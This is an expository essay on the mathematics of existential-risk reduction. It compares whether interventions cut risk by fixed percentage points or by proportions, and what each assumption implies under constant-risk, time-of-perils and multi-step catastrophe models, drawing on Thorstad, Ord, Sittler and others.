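# Whether interventions cut existential risk by fixed amounts or by proportions

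## What it means to cut a risk by points or by a share

An existential risk, in the definition that the philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* takes from Nick Bostrom, is one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a permanent, drastic loss of that life's potential. A permanent, brutal world dictatorship would count, even with billions of people still alive. Most of the mathematics on the subject leaves such cases out and treats the catastrophe as extinction. One reason Thorstad (2023) gives for this in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* is simplicity, since nothing of value follows extinction and the modeller can set the value of everything after it to zero.

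The baseline risk, r, is the chance of such a catastrophe this century without the intervention. Nobody can observe it, so the published figures are judgements. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the total at about one in six over the next hundred years. He gave about one in ten to AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, and about one in a thousand each to nuclear war and climate change. He added that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. A reader writing as MichaelA asked in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* whether even that range was too narrow.

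Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves eighty million lives in expectation, because it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving everyone. That figure counts only people now living, but writers who care about the long run also count everyone who would live afterwards. The value of survival is the expected worth of everything that follows if humanity gets through the century.

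### Two kinds of cut

A fixed cut lowers a risk r by a set number of percentage points, d, to r − d. A proportional cut lowers it by a set share, f, to (1 − f)r. In medicine and much of the philosophical literature, these are called absolute and relative risk reduction. The table shows what a fixed cut of one percentage point and a proportional cut of one tenth do to four baseline risks.

| Baseline risk | After a fixed cut of one point | After a proportional cut of one tenth | Points that the proportional cut removes |
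|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 18% | 2 |
| 10% | 9% | 9% | 1 |
| 2% | 1% | 1.8% | 0.2 |
| 0.5% | impossible | 0.45% | 0.05 |

At a baseline risk of 10%, a cut of one percentage point and a cut of one tenth both bring the risk down to 9%. At any known baseline, anyone can convert one description into the other with d = f × r, where d is the cut in points, f is the share removed and r is the baseline. Someone who is certain of the baseline therefore doesn't need to choose between them. The dispute is about what the same work would have achieved at a different baseline. If a programme brought a risk down from 10% to 9%, that result fits both rules equally well, and only a second result, at a different baseline, could favour one of them.

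### When the baseline changes

The difference is clearest when two people disagree about the size of the risk. Suppose a pessimist puts it at 20% and an optimist at 2%. If both believe a safety programme would cut the risk by one percentage point, they each expect it to save 80 million of the people now alive. If they instead believe it would cut the risk by a tenth, the pessimist expects it to save 160 million and the optimist 16 million.

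One person can also be unsure of the baseline risk. Someone who gives even odds to 20% and 2% has an average baseline of 11%, so a proportional cut of one tenth removes 1.1 points on average. If only present lives count, this is worth the same as a fixed cut of 1.1 points. But the proportional cut removes 2 points if the world is dangerous and only 0.2 if it is safe, while the fixed cut removes 1.1 either way. Humanity probably has a longer future in the safe world. If survival there is worth ten times as much, the fixed cut is about three times as valuable as the proportional one.

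A third case arises when an analyst applies an estimate made for one risk to another. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would remove 1% of the risk of biological catastrophe. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, applied that 1% to extinction risk from every source, lowering a baseline of 1% to 0.99%. He carried over the share, which gave a cut of one hundredth of a percentage point. If he had carried over the points instead, the cut would have depended on the biological baseline he chose. Thorstad reports that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of the expected number of such catastrophes in a century range from 0.0000016 to 0.02. A 1% reduction is less than two millionths of a point at the lowest estimate and two hundredths of a point at the highest.

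Finally, the risk may change while the intervention is still working. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Arvo Muñoz Morán's report for Rethink Priorities, gives an invented example in which the risk is 50% in each of the first two periods and 20% in the third. An action that halves the risk for all three periods lowers it to 25%, 25% and 10%. If the action is instead described by its initial effect, a cut of 25 points, the results for the first two periods are the same, but the third has an impossible risk of minus 5%.

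A probability cannot be negative, so a fixed cut can never exceed the baseline risk. The claim that a programme removes one percentage point whatever the risk is therefore false for baselines under 1%, and it would be odd if the programme had its full effect at every baseline down to 1% but not below. A fixed cut is best read as a claim about some range of baselines.

A proportional cut of up to 100% never takes a risk below zero, but it shrinks as the risk does. A cut of one tenth takes only 0.002 percentage points off a risk of 0.02%, and nothing off a risk of zero. Repeated proportional cuts of less than 100% also never eliminate a risk. Ten successive cuts of one tenth bring a risk of 20% down to about 7%, and ten more leave more than 2%, whereas twenty successive cuts of one percentage point would eliminate it. If catastrophe is certain, a cut of 10 points and a cut of 10% are the same.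 An intervention could also cut risk by a set amount of log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of an event divided by the chance of its not happening), which behaves much like a proportional cut while the risk is small.

### A share of what

A claim to cut "one tenth of the risk" is unclear unless it names the risk. By Ord's estimates, removing a tenth of the danger from AI would cut total existential risk by one percentage point, or about 6% of the total. Removing a tenth of the danger from nuclear war would cut it by one hundredth of a point, or about 0.06% of the total. Both programmes reduce their own target risk by the same share, but the first reduces total risk a hundred times as much. *Total existential risk*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good), explains that the total lets people compare separate risks by how much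 each contributes to it. This comparison assumes that the catastrophes are equally severe.

In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad splits the total risk, r, into the chance of a biological catastrophe, b, and the chance of a catastrophe from any other source, n, so that r = b + n. He assumes for simplicity that the two never happen in the same century. An action that removes 1% of the biological risk lowers the total to 0.99b + n and leaves n, which he calls background risk, unchanged.

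Whether an action against one risk has a fixed or proportional effect depends on which risks people disagree about. Suppose two people agree that the biological risk is 2%, but one puts all other risks at 18%, mostly because of AI, and the other puts them at 1%. Their totals are 20% and 3%. A programme that removes a tenth of the biological risk removes 0.2 points for both, so its effect is fixed, although it is 1% of the pessimist's total and nearly 7% of the optimist's. If they had disagreed about the biological risk instead, the same programme would have removed more points for whoever thought that risk was higher.

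### How the wording misleads

"A 10% reduction" in risk can mean a cut of a tenth of the risk or a cut of 10 percentage points, and specialists sometimes confuse the two. Thorstad explained the distinction in a blog post that Eevee and Thorstad (2023) shared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 3 July 2023 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He correctly gave three examples of a 10% relative reduction: 80% to 72%, 20% to 18%, and 2% to 1.8%. For a 10% absolute reduction, he gave 80% to 70%, 20% to 18%, and 10% to 0%. The second of these should be 20% to 10%, and the figures he printed repeat the relative example from the previous paragraph.

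A commenter, Zachary Brown, pointed this out the same day, and Thorstad replied within half an hour: "Whoops, thanks!" Neither mentioned a second error in the same passage, where r − f is called the relative reduction although it is the absolute reduction. Both errors were still in Thorstad's Forum post in June 2026. They don't affect his argument there, which concerns Bostrom's claim about cutting risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" and depends on the distinction between the risk in one century and the total risk over a billion years. The paper version has a correct example, a 20% absolute reduction that takes the risk from 30% to 10%.

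In both the post and the papers, Thorstad uses the letter f for the size of the cut whether he means percentage points or a share of the risk, so a reader who sees "f = 0.1" cannot tell whether a 20% risk falls to 10% or to 18%. Using separate letters, d for points and f for shares, makes the two harder to confuse.

### Where the question came from

The issue entered the literature through an unpublished manuscript, Ord's *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014). Several writers had already argued that reducing existential risk matters overwhelmingly because the future at stake is so large. Ord replied that on "a simple and natural model" the value is "large, but not overwhelming", and set out the assumptions needed to make it vast.

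The kind of cut is central to that model. *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler 2018, also circulated under the name Tom Adamczewski, 2017) starts from Ord's manuscript and reports the reasoning. If every century carries the same risk, a low risk means a long future, so each percentage point removed is worth more. But a point should also be much harder to remove when very few remain. The paper therefore treats the cut as a fraction of the risk, "regardless of its value beforehand", and under that assumption the two effects exactly cancel. To illustrate the difficulty, Ord suggested that halving this century's risk might require people to give up new technologies or live under much stronger surveillance.

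The proportional cut rests here on the intuition that the last points of risk are harder to remove than the first. Sittler calls the proportional cut a plausible model, and Muñoz Morán, who relaxes four of the six assumptions in this line of work, keeps it because he finds its diminishing returns realistic. The intuition is reasonable, but it does not show that the difficulty rises in exact proportion as the risk falls, which the exact cancellation requires.

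Ord's result conflicts with the common belief that a high risk makes the work more urgent. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad writes that people often hold this belief because we should usually do more about probable threats than improbable ones. The belief is sound for ordinary dangers, but it tacitly assumes that the work cuts risk by a proportion. For example, a smoke alarm that prevents a given share of fire deaths does more good in a house that is more likely to burn. A high existential risk, however, may persist into later centuries and shorten the future that the work protects. Riley Harris, in a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, explains that a high risk probably means a short future, while halving a low risk removes little risk.

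According to *Existential risk*, a forum post that examines the claim, Ord said in a podcast interview after *The Precipice* came out that reducing the risk is worth pursuing whether the risk is high or low. If it is low, a small reduction is still very valuable because the future is long. If it is high, the world has probably neglected the problem, so extra effort achieves more. A commenter on the post objected that this treats the risk as constant forever, while Ord's book describes a time of perils, a dangerous period after which the risk could settle at a very low level. In that case, the commenter argued, the value of the work is roughly proportional to the amount of risk it removes during the dangerous period. If that period is short, pessimists should value the work more than optimists do if they think it cuts risk by a proportion, and about the same if they think it cuts risk by a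 fixed amount.

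## How the choice changes the value of reducing risk

An intervention is worth the number of percentage points it takes off the risk multiplied by the value of humanity's survival, S. Without the intervention, the expected value of the future is (1 − r)S, because S is realized only if the catastrophe does not happen. Lowering the risk from r to r′ raises the expected value to (1 − r′)S, a gain of (r − r′)S. A fixed cut of d is therefore worth d × S, and a proportional cut of a fraction f is worth f × r × S.

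The rule holds if the intervention changes only this century's risk and the catastrophe is extinction. Preventing a catastrophe that leaves something of value, as a permanent dictatorship might, would be worth less than the rule implies.

If only people now alive count, S is the same for everyone. If later generations also count, a high risk that persists lowers S, so how a pessimist's valuation compares with an optimist's depends on how S changes with r. If S stays the same as r rises, a fixed cut is worth the same to both, and a proportional cut is worth more to the pessimist. If S halves whenever r doubles, a proportional cut is worth the same to both, and a fixed cut is worth less to the pessimist.

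### When every century is equally dangerous

In the constant-risk model every century has the same value v and carries the same risk r, for ever. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calls it the Simple Model and credits it to Ord and to Sittler under his other name, Adamczewski. Getting through this century secures its value, v. The next century adds v with probability 1 − r, the one after it adds v with probability (1 − r)², and so on without end. The sum is

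S = v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r.

At a risk of 2% the value of survival is 50v, or fifty centuries like this one. At 20% it is 5v.

Putting v/r into the general rule gives dv/r for a fixed cut d. For a proportional cut f, it gives f × r × v/r, which simplifies to fv, so the baseline risk doesn't matter. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.5v to an optimist who puts it at 2% and 0.05v to a pessimist who puts it at 20%. Cutting it by a tenth is worth 0.1v to both, because the optimist removes 0.2 points with fifty centuries at stake and the pessimist removes 2 points with five centuries at stake.

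Both kinds of cut are worth at most v, the value of one century. A proportional cut can remove no more than the whole risk, and a fixed cut d cannot exceed the baseline r, so dv/r cannot exceed v. However long the future may be, making this century perfectly safe is worth only one extra century. Thorstad uses this limit to argue against the view that reducing existential risk is astronomically important. An action that removes one trillionth of this century's risk is worth one trillionth of a century of human life. With eight billion people alive throughout, that is less than one year of one person's life, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

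Sittler reaches the same result by counting centuries. He separates this century's risk, r₁, from the risk r in every later century, so the expected number of centuries that humanity survives is (1 − r₁)/r. Each percentage point cut from r₁ adds 0.01/r centuries, an amount that depends only on the later risk.

As Ord pointed out, the baseline risk cancels out of the same formula exactly if a given effort removes a share f of the risk and r₁ equals r. The gain is then f centuries at every baseline, so halving the risk adds half a century and removing it altogether would add one. In Ord's words, there is "no sweet spot" between a high baseline and a low one. He still thought that half a century of civilisation might be worth having at a proportionate price.

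A slip in Sittler's paper makes the proportional assumption look more damaging than it is. He writes that if the risk is 1% in every century, halving this century's risk would add fifty centuries. But halving 1% removes only half a percentage point. By his own formula, removing 100 points would add a hundred centuries, so removing half a point adds half a century. Adding fifty centuries would require removing 50 points, which is impossible when the risk is 1%. He makes the same mistake when he says that halving a risk of 50% adds one century, as the right figure is again half a century. When he then treats the cut as a share of the risk and gets half a century, he calls the result "dramatically lower than our previous estimate". That estimate should also have been half a century, because halving a known risk is the same act under either description. The slip does not change the fact that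 the level of risk cancels out under the proportional assumption.

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the distinction between absolute and relative reduction "can only harm the pessimist". He imagines an objector who defends the pessimist by pointing out that cutting a risk from 20% to 10% may be harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%, and who proposes comparing a cut from 20% to 19% with a cut from 2% to 1%. Thorstad replies that the value of a fixed cut is dv/r, so the same cut is worth a hundred times as much at a baseline of 0.2% as at 20%.

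The algebra is right, but it compares the value of two outcomes, while the objector's complaint was about the effort each would take. Suppose a given amount of work removes percentage points of risk in proportion to r^k, so that a fixed cut has k = 0 and a proportional cut has k = 1. In the constant-risk model, the value of the work then varies as r^(k − 1). The work is worth more on the pessimist's estimate of risk only if k is greater than 1, meaning that doubling the risk more than doubles the points the same work removes. Lowering the log-odds by a set amount falls just short of this. A reduction of 0.1 is worth about 0.09v at a baseline risk of 2% and 0.08v at 20%.

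Two changes to the model also make a proportional cut worth less when risk is high, as the pessimist believes it is. If the value of a century grows steadily with time, Thorstad finds that the cut is worth fv/r, ten times as much at 2% risk as at 20%. The other change is to cut risk by a share f in every century to come, which Michael Dickens (2020), in *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?*, hopes lasting institutions could achieve. This is worth f/(1 − f) times v/r, so it too is worth more when baseline risk is low.

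### When the danger is temporary

Ord's cancellation works only if this century's risk equals the later risk. Sittler uses separate symbols for the two, r₁ for this century's risk and r for the later risk, which makes a proportional cut worth f × (r₁/r) × v. The cut is therefore worth more if the present is more dangerous or later centuries are safer. Most people who think the present risk is very high, including Ord, also accept the time of perils hypothesis and expect the danger to pass.

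In the simplest case, this century is the only dangerous one and the risk in every later century is q. The value of survival, S, is v/q, whatever the risk is now. If q is 0.1%, S is 1,000v. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 10v to both the pessimist and the optimist. Cutting it by a tenth is worth 20v if the baseline is 20% and 2v if it is 2%. This supports the commenter who objected, in defence of Ord's book, that the value of work in the dangerous period depends on the amount of risk it removes. The table compares these results with those of the constant-risk model.

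| Model and kind of cut | Gain | At r = 2% | At r = 20% | As the baseline rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, one point off | dv/r | 0.5v | 0.05v | falls |
| Constant risk, one tenth off | fv | 0.1v | 0.1v | stays the same |
| One perilous century, then 0.1%, one point off | dv/q | 10v | 10v | stays the same |
| One perilous century, then 0.1%, one tenth off | frv/q | 2v | 20v | rises in proportion |

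The pessimist has more reason to act than the optimist in only one of the four cases, where interventions cut risk proportionally and the danger is temporary. But every cut in the table is worth at least twenty times as much, at both baselines, if the danger is temporary. A pessimist who believes that the danger will last one century and that interventions cut risk by fixed amounts has no more reason to act than an optimist who shares those beliefs, but far more than anyone who believes the risk is constant.

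The picture changes if the peril lasts several centuries. Let it last N centuries, with risk r in each, and let the safe period afterwards be worth V, which is v(1 − q)/q. Thorstad's formula for the gain from a proportional cut this century is

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) fV.

The 2022 paper correctly labels this as the value of the action, but the later draft uses the symbol for the value of the world instead. The left term is the gain within the perilous period and cannot exceed v. The right term is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety, and it accounts for nearly all the value when q is small. Dividing the whole expression by f × r gives S, and multiplying S by d gives the value of a fixed cut, whose main term is d(1 − r)^(N−1) V.

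The value of a fixed cut depends on r only through the chance of surviving the remaining N − 1 perilous centuries. A higher r lowers that chance, so the pessimist values a fixed cut less whenever the peril outlasts this century. With a proportional cut, a higher r also means that the cut removes more percentage points. Its value is therefore proportional to r(1 − r)^(N−1), which rises until r = 1/N and then falls. A proportional cut is worth most at a baseline risk of 50% if the peril lasts two centuries, 20% if it lasts five, and 2% if it lasts fifty.

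These are the gains when the later risk is 0.1%.

| Perilous centuries | One point off, r = 2% | One point off, r = 20% | One tenth off, r = 2% | One tenth off, r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10v | 10v | 2v | 20v |
| 5 | 9.3v | 4.1v | 1.9v | 8.3v |
| 10 | 8.4v | 1.4v | 1.7v | 2.8v |
| 20 | 7.0v | 0.2v | 1.4v | 0.4v |
| 50 | 4.0v | 0.05v | 0.8v | 0.1v |

Cutting risk by one tenth is worth more on the pessimist's estimate of 20% than on the optimist's estimate of 2% if the peril lasts twelve centuries or less, and worth less if it lasts thirteen or more. If it lasts fifty centuries, the value on the pessimist's estimate is nearly the same as in the constant-risk model, because a 20% risk leaves humanity almost no chance of reaching the safe period.

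Thorstad illustrates this with a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long, happy life follows, the person should spend heavily on getting through it. If it lasts a year, the chance of surviving is almost zero whatever the person does, so it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

Even when a dangerous period lasts many centuries, the value of an intervention is proportional to the risk it removes, provided that risk is measured over the whole period. With a risk of 20% in each of five centuries, the chance of failing to reach safety is about 67%. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point lowers that chance by only 0.41 points, because four more dangerous centuries remain. An analyst who multiplies the full one-point cut by the value of a safe future therefore overstates the gain by more than a factor of two.

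### How much the temporary danger needs to be likely

The time of perils hypothesis requires a short period of high risk followed by very low risk. If the later risk is 1% rather than 0.1%, the value of a given cut in risk falls about tenfold. Thorstad doubts that the hypothesis is true in this demanding form. He argues that pessimists think the present is dangerous because of new technologies, and that future technologies will be even more powerful, so pessimists need to explain why they expect the risk to fall.

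Thorstad examines several reasons to believe the hypothesis. The astronomer Carl Sagan, and Ord after him, hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power. Thorstad finds this hope short on detail. He calculates that if a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for all of humanity, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk, far less than the hypothesis needs. He prefers an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people who grow richer gain less from each further bit of consumption and have more to lose, so they move labour and research into safety. Under a range of conditions, risk in the model rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that in the model consumption is the source of the danger, while most pessimists fear technology. The model also assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally,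 but pessimists themselves complain that the world neglects these risks.

*High risk, low reward* sets aside, in a footnote, the possibility that advanced AI could end the peril by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage the risks. A commenter on Harris's summary objected that this is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils, so omitting it leaves the strongest argument unanswered. Another commenter defended the omission because the question is too big for one paper, but agreed that it deserved more than a footnote. Thorstad's paper shows that the astronomical case depends on the danger being temporary and that some arguments for this are weak, but because of the omission it does not rule out a temporary danger.

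Sittler argues that the dispute depends on where the risk comes from. If a few causes, such as great-power war and pandemics, account for most of the danger, then a civilisation that has lasted a thousand centuries has very probably dealt with them, and its risk must have fallen. If instead each new technology is a draw from a bottomless urn, and any draw could be fatal, surviving many draws gives little protection against the next. Even at a risk of one in a million per century, the chance of lasting a billion years would be about one in 20,000. Two developments could still lower the risk in the urn case. Humanity might eventually discover every dangerous technology, or it might spread to settlements so far apart that one disaster could not reach them all. Sittler points out that discovering every dangerous technology could itself be deadly. If it meant developing 500 technologies, each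 with an independent 1% chance of destroying civilisation, the chance of surviving them all would be under 1%.

A person can compare the two kinds of cut without settling whether risk is constant or falls after a perilous period, by giving each model some probability. A constant risk of 20% per century would give humanity about one chance in 10⁹⁶⁹ of lasting a million years, and few people could claim to be that sure it won't. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, in its critique of Thorstad, puts the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at five or ten percent. Suppose a pessimist who puts this century's risk at 20% gives 10% probability to a single perilous century followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, and 90% to constant risk. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth 1.05v, and cutting it by one tenth is worth 2.1v. In both cases the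 perils model supplies about 96% of the value. An optimist who puts the risk at 2%, with the same beliefs about the models, would value the one-point cut at 1.45v and the one-tenth cut at 0.29v. So even a small credence in a short peril is enough to make the pessimist value proportional cuts more than the optimist does. The peril does have to be short, because the same credence in twenty perilous centuries would add almost nothing for the pessimist.

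### When one person is unsure of the baseline

When an analyst is unsure of the risk, working from the average risk can understate the value of reducing it. Suppose the constant-risk model is true, and the analyst gives even odds to r = 2% and r = 40%. At the average risk of 21%, S is about 4.8v, and taking one percentage point off the risk is worth about 0.05v. But the same reduction is worth 0.5v at 2%, where the future is worth much more, and 0.025v at 40%. The average of these is about 0.26v, more than five times the figure at the average risk.

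The discrepancy arises because the value of cutting risk by one percentage point varies as 1/r, which rises steeply as r approaches zero. About 95% of the expected value in the example comes from the possibility that the world is fairly safe. For a fixed cut, someone with these beliefs should value the work as if they were certain the risk was 3.8%. Very low values of r cannot raise the expected value without limit, because a risk smaller than one point cannot be cut by a whole point, and the value is capped at v for every baseline.

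A proportional cut of 5% is worth 0.05v whether the risk is 2%, 40% or the average of the two. It removes 1.05 points on average, almost the same as the fixed cut, but is worth less than a fifth as much because nearly all of those points come off in the dangerous world. Two analysts could therefore agree on the average risk and the average number of points removed, yet differ about fivefold on the value of the work because one assumes a fixed cut and the other a proportional one.

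If only this century is perilous, an analyst can work from the average risk of 21%. S is 1,000v whether this century's risk is 2% or 40%, so a one-point cut is worth 10v and a 5% proportional cut is worth 10.5v on average, the same as at 21%. With five perilous centuries, working from 21% undervalues the one-point cut, at 3.9v instead of about 5.3v, and overvalues the proportional cut, at 4.1v instead of about 1.8v. A careful estimate therefore needs the spread of possible baselines as well as their average, unless the danger will end with this century.

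### When the reason for the danger affects the future

A high risk can lower the value of survival by making later catastrophes more likely. Philip Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* (2018) argues that it can also be evidence about how good the surviving future would be. In his example, violence may decline until humanity is permanently at peace, or some anger may always remain and keep causing mass torture and world wars. A world war that threatens extinction is more likely if people are permanently violent, so preventing one tends to save worlds with violent people in them. The future of those worlds may be worth much less than average, and in the extreme case it might be worth less than nothing. An asteroid strike is no more likely in a violent world than in a peaceful one, so deflecting an asteroid saves worlds that are average in this respect.

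If riskier worlds also have less valuable futures, a proportional cut in existential risk is worth less than a fixed cut that removes the same amount of risk on average. Suppose, with invented figures, that the peaceful and violent hypotheses are equally likely. In the peaceful world, the risk of a war that ends humanity is 1% and survival is worth 1,000v. In the violent world, the risk is 19% and survival is worth 100v. A programme that lowers the risk by one percentage point in either world is worth 10v in the peaceful world and 1v in the violent one. Its average value is 5.5v, which is one percentage point times the average value of survival, 550v. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk also lowers it by one point on average, since the average risk is 10%. But it lowers the risk by only 0.1 points in the peaceful world, which is worth 1v, and by 1.9 points in the violent world, which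 is worth 1.9v, so its average value is 1.45v.

Commenters on Trammell's post gave reasons to doubt the inference from danger to a poor future. One said that much of the risk comes from accidents, which reveal little about how violent people are. Trammell agreed that work against nuclear war also prevents accidents, and that it might not differ much from asteroid deflection. Another doubted that one person's readiness to start a nuclear war would reveal much about long-run human behaviour, since behaviour varies with people and their circumstances. A third thought that broad considerations, such as agents' tendency to seek what makes them happier, determine most of the future's value whichever danger humanity escapes.

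If work against bioterrorism prevents extinction, then someone was both willing and able to cause it. That is evidence that the danger will continue, with others willing and able to do so using other technologies in later centuries. S is then lower than it seemed before extinction was prevented, even if the survivors' lives are as good as anyone hoped.

Cutting risk by a tenth removes 2 percentage points at a baseline of 20% and 0.2 points at a baseline of 2%. The pessimist therefore values the cut more, unless the value of survival, S, is less than a tenth as high in the more dangerous world. A fixed cut removes the same number of points at both baselines, so the pessimist values it less if S is at all lower in the more dangerous world, for whatever reason.

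## What different causes of catastrophe imply about the size of a cut

The fixed and proportional rules used so far are assumptions about how many points the same work would remove at a different baseline. An analyst with a model of how the catastrophe would happen can derive that number instead. The five models below lead to different rules, some of which are neither fixed nor proportional.

### A chain of necessary steps

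Some catastrophes need several things to go wrong in succession. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive and rebuild. A virus engineered by terrorists would have to get past all three to cause extinction, so the chance that it does is

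p = c × g × e.

Here c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Halving c, g or e halves p, the risk of extinction. Suppose c is 50%, g is 40% and e is 10%, so the risk is 2%. Better prevention that halves c cuts it to 1%. A pessimist who thinks humanity is less resilient might put e at 50%, which makes the risk 10%, and the same prevention would cut that to 5%. The proportional cut is the same, but the pessimist's estimate falls by five percentage points instead of one.

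Work on one link can cut the total risk by the same proportion on both views even if it cuts that link by a fixed amount. If prevention lowers c by ten points, from 50% to 40%, the total falls by a fifth on both views, from 2% to 1.6% on the first and from 10% to 8% on the second. The proportion is the same because the two people disagree about a different link from the one the work targets. If they disagreed about c instead, a fixed cut in c would remove the same number of points from the total for both of them.

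Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which of the three probabilities they can halve most often, and warn that a probability close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a smaller one. A large asteroid that causes a catastrophe will almost certainly cause a global one, so they would spend nothing on response and put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food. The warning matters most to people who think the total risk is high, because the total is the product of the three probabilities and cannot exceed the smallest of them. If the total is 90%, each probability must be at least 90%, and three equal ones would each be about 97%. The proportional rule then depends on halving probabilities close to 100%, which they think may be very hard.

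Their formula leaves out interactions between the layers, as they acknowledge. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic, for example, might slow research on a treatment. One underlying weakness, such as poor international cooperation, can also damage several layers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure when it happens in machinery. If a programme improved cooperation enough to lower each of the three probabilities by a tenth, the total would fall by 27%. The cut would still be proportional, but much larger than an estimate for any single layer would suggest.

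When a catastrophe requires many steps, uncertainty about each step also makes the total risk vary widely across the possible cases. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, observes that most models of AI catastrophe consist of discrete steps, and argues that the spread of risk around the central estimate matters at least as much as the estimate. In a hypothetical chain of six steps, each step is equally likely to have a probability of 30% or 90%, independently of the others. The total risk averages 4.7%, but is 53% if all six steps are at 90% and under 0.1% if all six are at 30%. More than half of the average comes from the 11% of cases in which at least five steps are at 90%. A proportional cut therefore achieves more than half of its average reduction in those few very dangerous cases, where the value of survival may be lowest.

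### Separate routes to catastrophe

Other dangers are separate, and any one of them would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each. A project that eliminates a 1% risk lowers the total by a full percentage point, from 1% to 0, if there is no other danger. If the other dangers together pose a 99% risk, the same project lowers the total only from 99.01% to 99%, because in nearly every case where it prevents one catastrophe, another happens anyway.

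A cut of d points in one route lowers the total by d multiplied by the chance of surviving everything else. Thorstad's simplified sum of biological and other risks leaves out this multiplier, so in it a programme that removes a tenth of a 2% biological risk always takes 0.2 points off the total. With the multiplier, the programme takes off 0.198 points if the other risks come to 1% and 0.164 if they come to 18%, which is still nearly a fixed cut. The effect shrinks greatly only if the other risks are very high, to 0.02 points when they come to 90%.

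However, eliminating the 1% risk raises the chance of survival by the same proportion in both worlds, about one hundredth of its starting value. The chance rises from 99% to 100% in the first world and from 0.99% to 1% in the second.

A budget for reducing existential risk can do more good by slightly improving humanity's odds against the worse of two catastrophes than by greatly improving its odds against the other. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, imagine two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving, which gives a 1.6% chance of surviving both. Raising the 4% to 9% increases the chance of surviving both to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% increases it only to 3.2%.

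In one model, each dollar spent on a risk adds a fixed number of percentage points to the chance of surviving it. The best allocation provably favours risks for which the chance of survival is low relative to the points each dollar adds. So even if spending has a fixed effect on each risk, the more probable catastrophe deserves more money than those points alone would suggest. Because the model assumes the fixed effect, this result shows how risks combine but is not evidence that real spending works that way.

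Elga and colleagues then tested whether people see this. In their first experiment, 783 Americans each divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks, several times over, after reading how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce it. The participants spread the money too evenly. They responded fairly well to differences in what the money could achieve but much less well to differences in the chance of survival. When the researchers fitted a simple formula to the choices, the chance of survival had a weight of 0.97, compared with 3.63 for the best allocations. The bias persisted when the researchers reworded the task to emphasise survival. People who allocate money by intuition may therefore neglect how separate risks combine.

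The neglect matters much only when some risk is high. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elga agreed that the difference is modest when humanity has more than a 90% chance of surviving each risk, and noted that Ord makes a similar point in an appendix to *The Precipice*. He calculated that if the chance of surviving one of the risks is 80%, cutting that risk does about 24% more for overall survival than the rival intervention in his example.

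### Repeated chances

A danger can also return year after year. If the hazard is h per year, the risk over T years is 1 − exp(−hT), and halving the hazard replaces the chance of survival with its square root. With a baseline risk of 10%, the chance of survival rises from 90% to about 95%, so the risk falls to 5.1%. With a baseline risk of 90%, the chance of survival rises from 10% to about 32%, so the risk falls only to 68%.

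At the low baseline, the danger would hardly ever strike twice, so preventing half of the strikes prevents nearly half of the catastrophes. At the high baseline, it would strike 2.3 times on average if humanity could carry on after each strike. Preventing half of those strikes still leaves more than one on average, and a single strike is enough to cause a catastrophe, so the risk falls by much less than half.

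The proportion by which a defence cuts the risk of natural extinction depends on the period considered. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) concluded from the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. At one in 87,000, the risk is about 0.1% over a century and 90% over 200,000 years. A defence that permanently halved the yearly chance would halve the risk over the century, but would reduce the risk over 200,000 years only to 68%.

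A small proportional cut in the hazard lowers the risk by the most percentage points when the baseline risk is about 63%, and by fewer when it is higher or lower. This holds only if the whole hazard shrinks. Hazards from independent sources add up, so reducing one of them by a given amount multiplies the chance of survival by the same factor however large the others are, as with separate routes to catastrophe.

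How long the danger lasts matters in the same way. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year and a treaty halves it for ten years. If the danger lasts only those ten years, the risk falls from 9.5% to 4.9%, a cut of 4.6 points. If it lasts a century, the risk falls from 63.2% to 61.3%, a cut of 1.9 points. Someone who is pessimistic because they think the danger will last longer should therefore expect the same treaty to remove fewer points than an optimist would.

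### A difficulty threshold

Some work achieves nothing until it is finished. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) sets out a simple model in which a problem takes a fixed amount of effort, D, to solve, and any less achieves nothing. The model fits research questions that people need to answer only once, such as how to build a fusion reactor or how to write down human values precisely. Some scenarios for how hard it will be to control advanced AI also fit the model.

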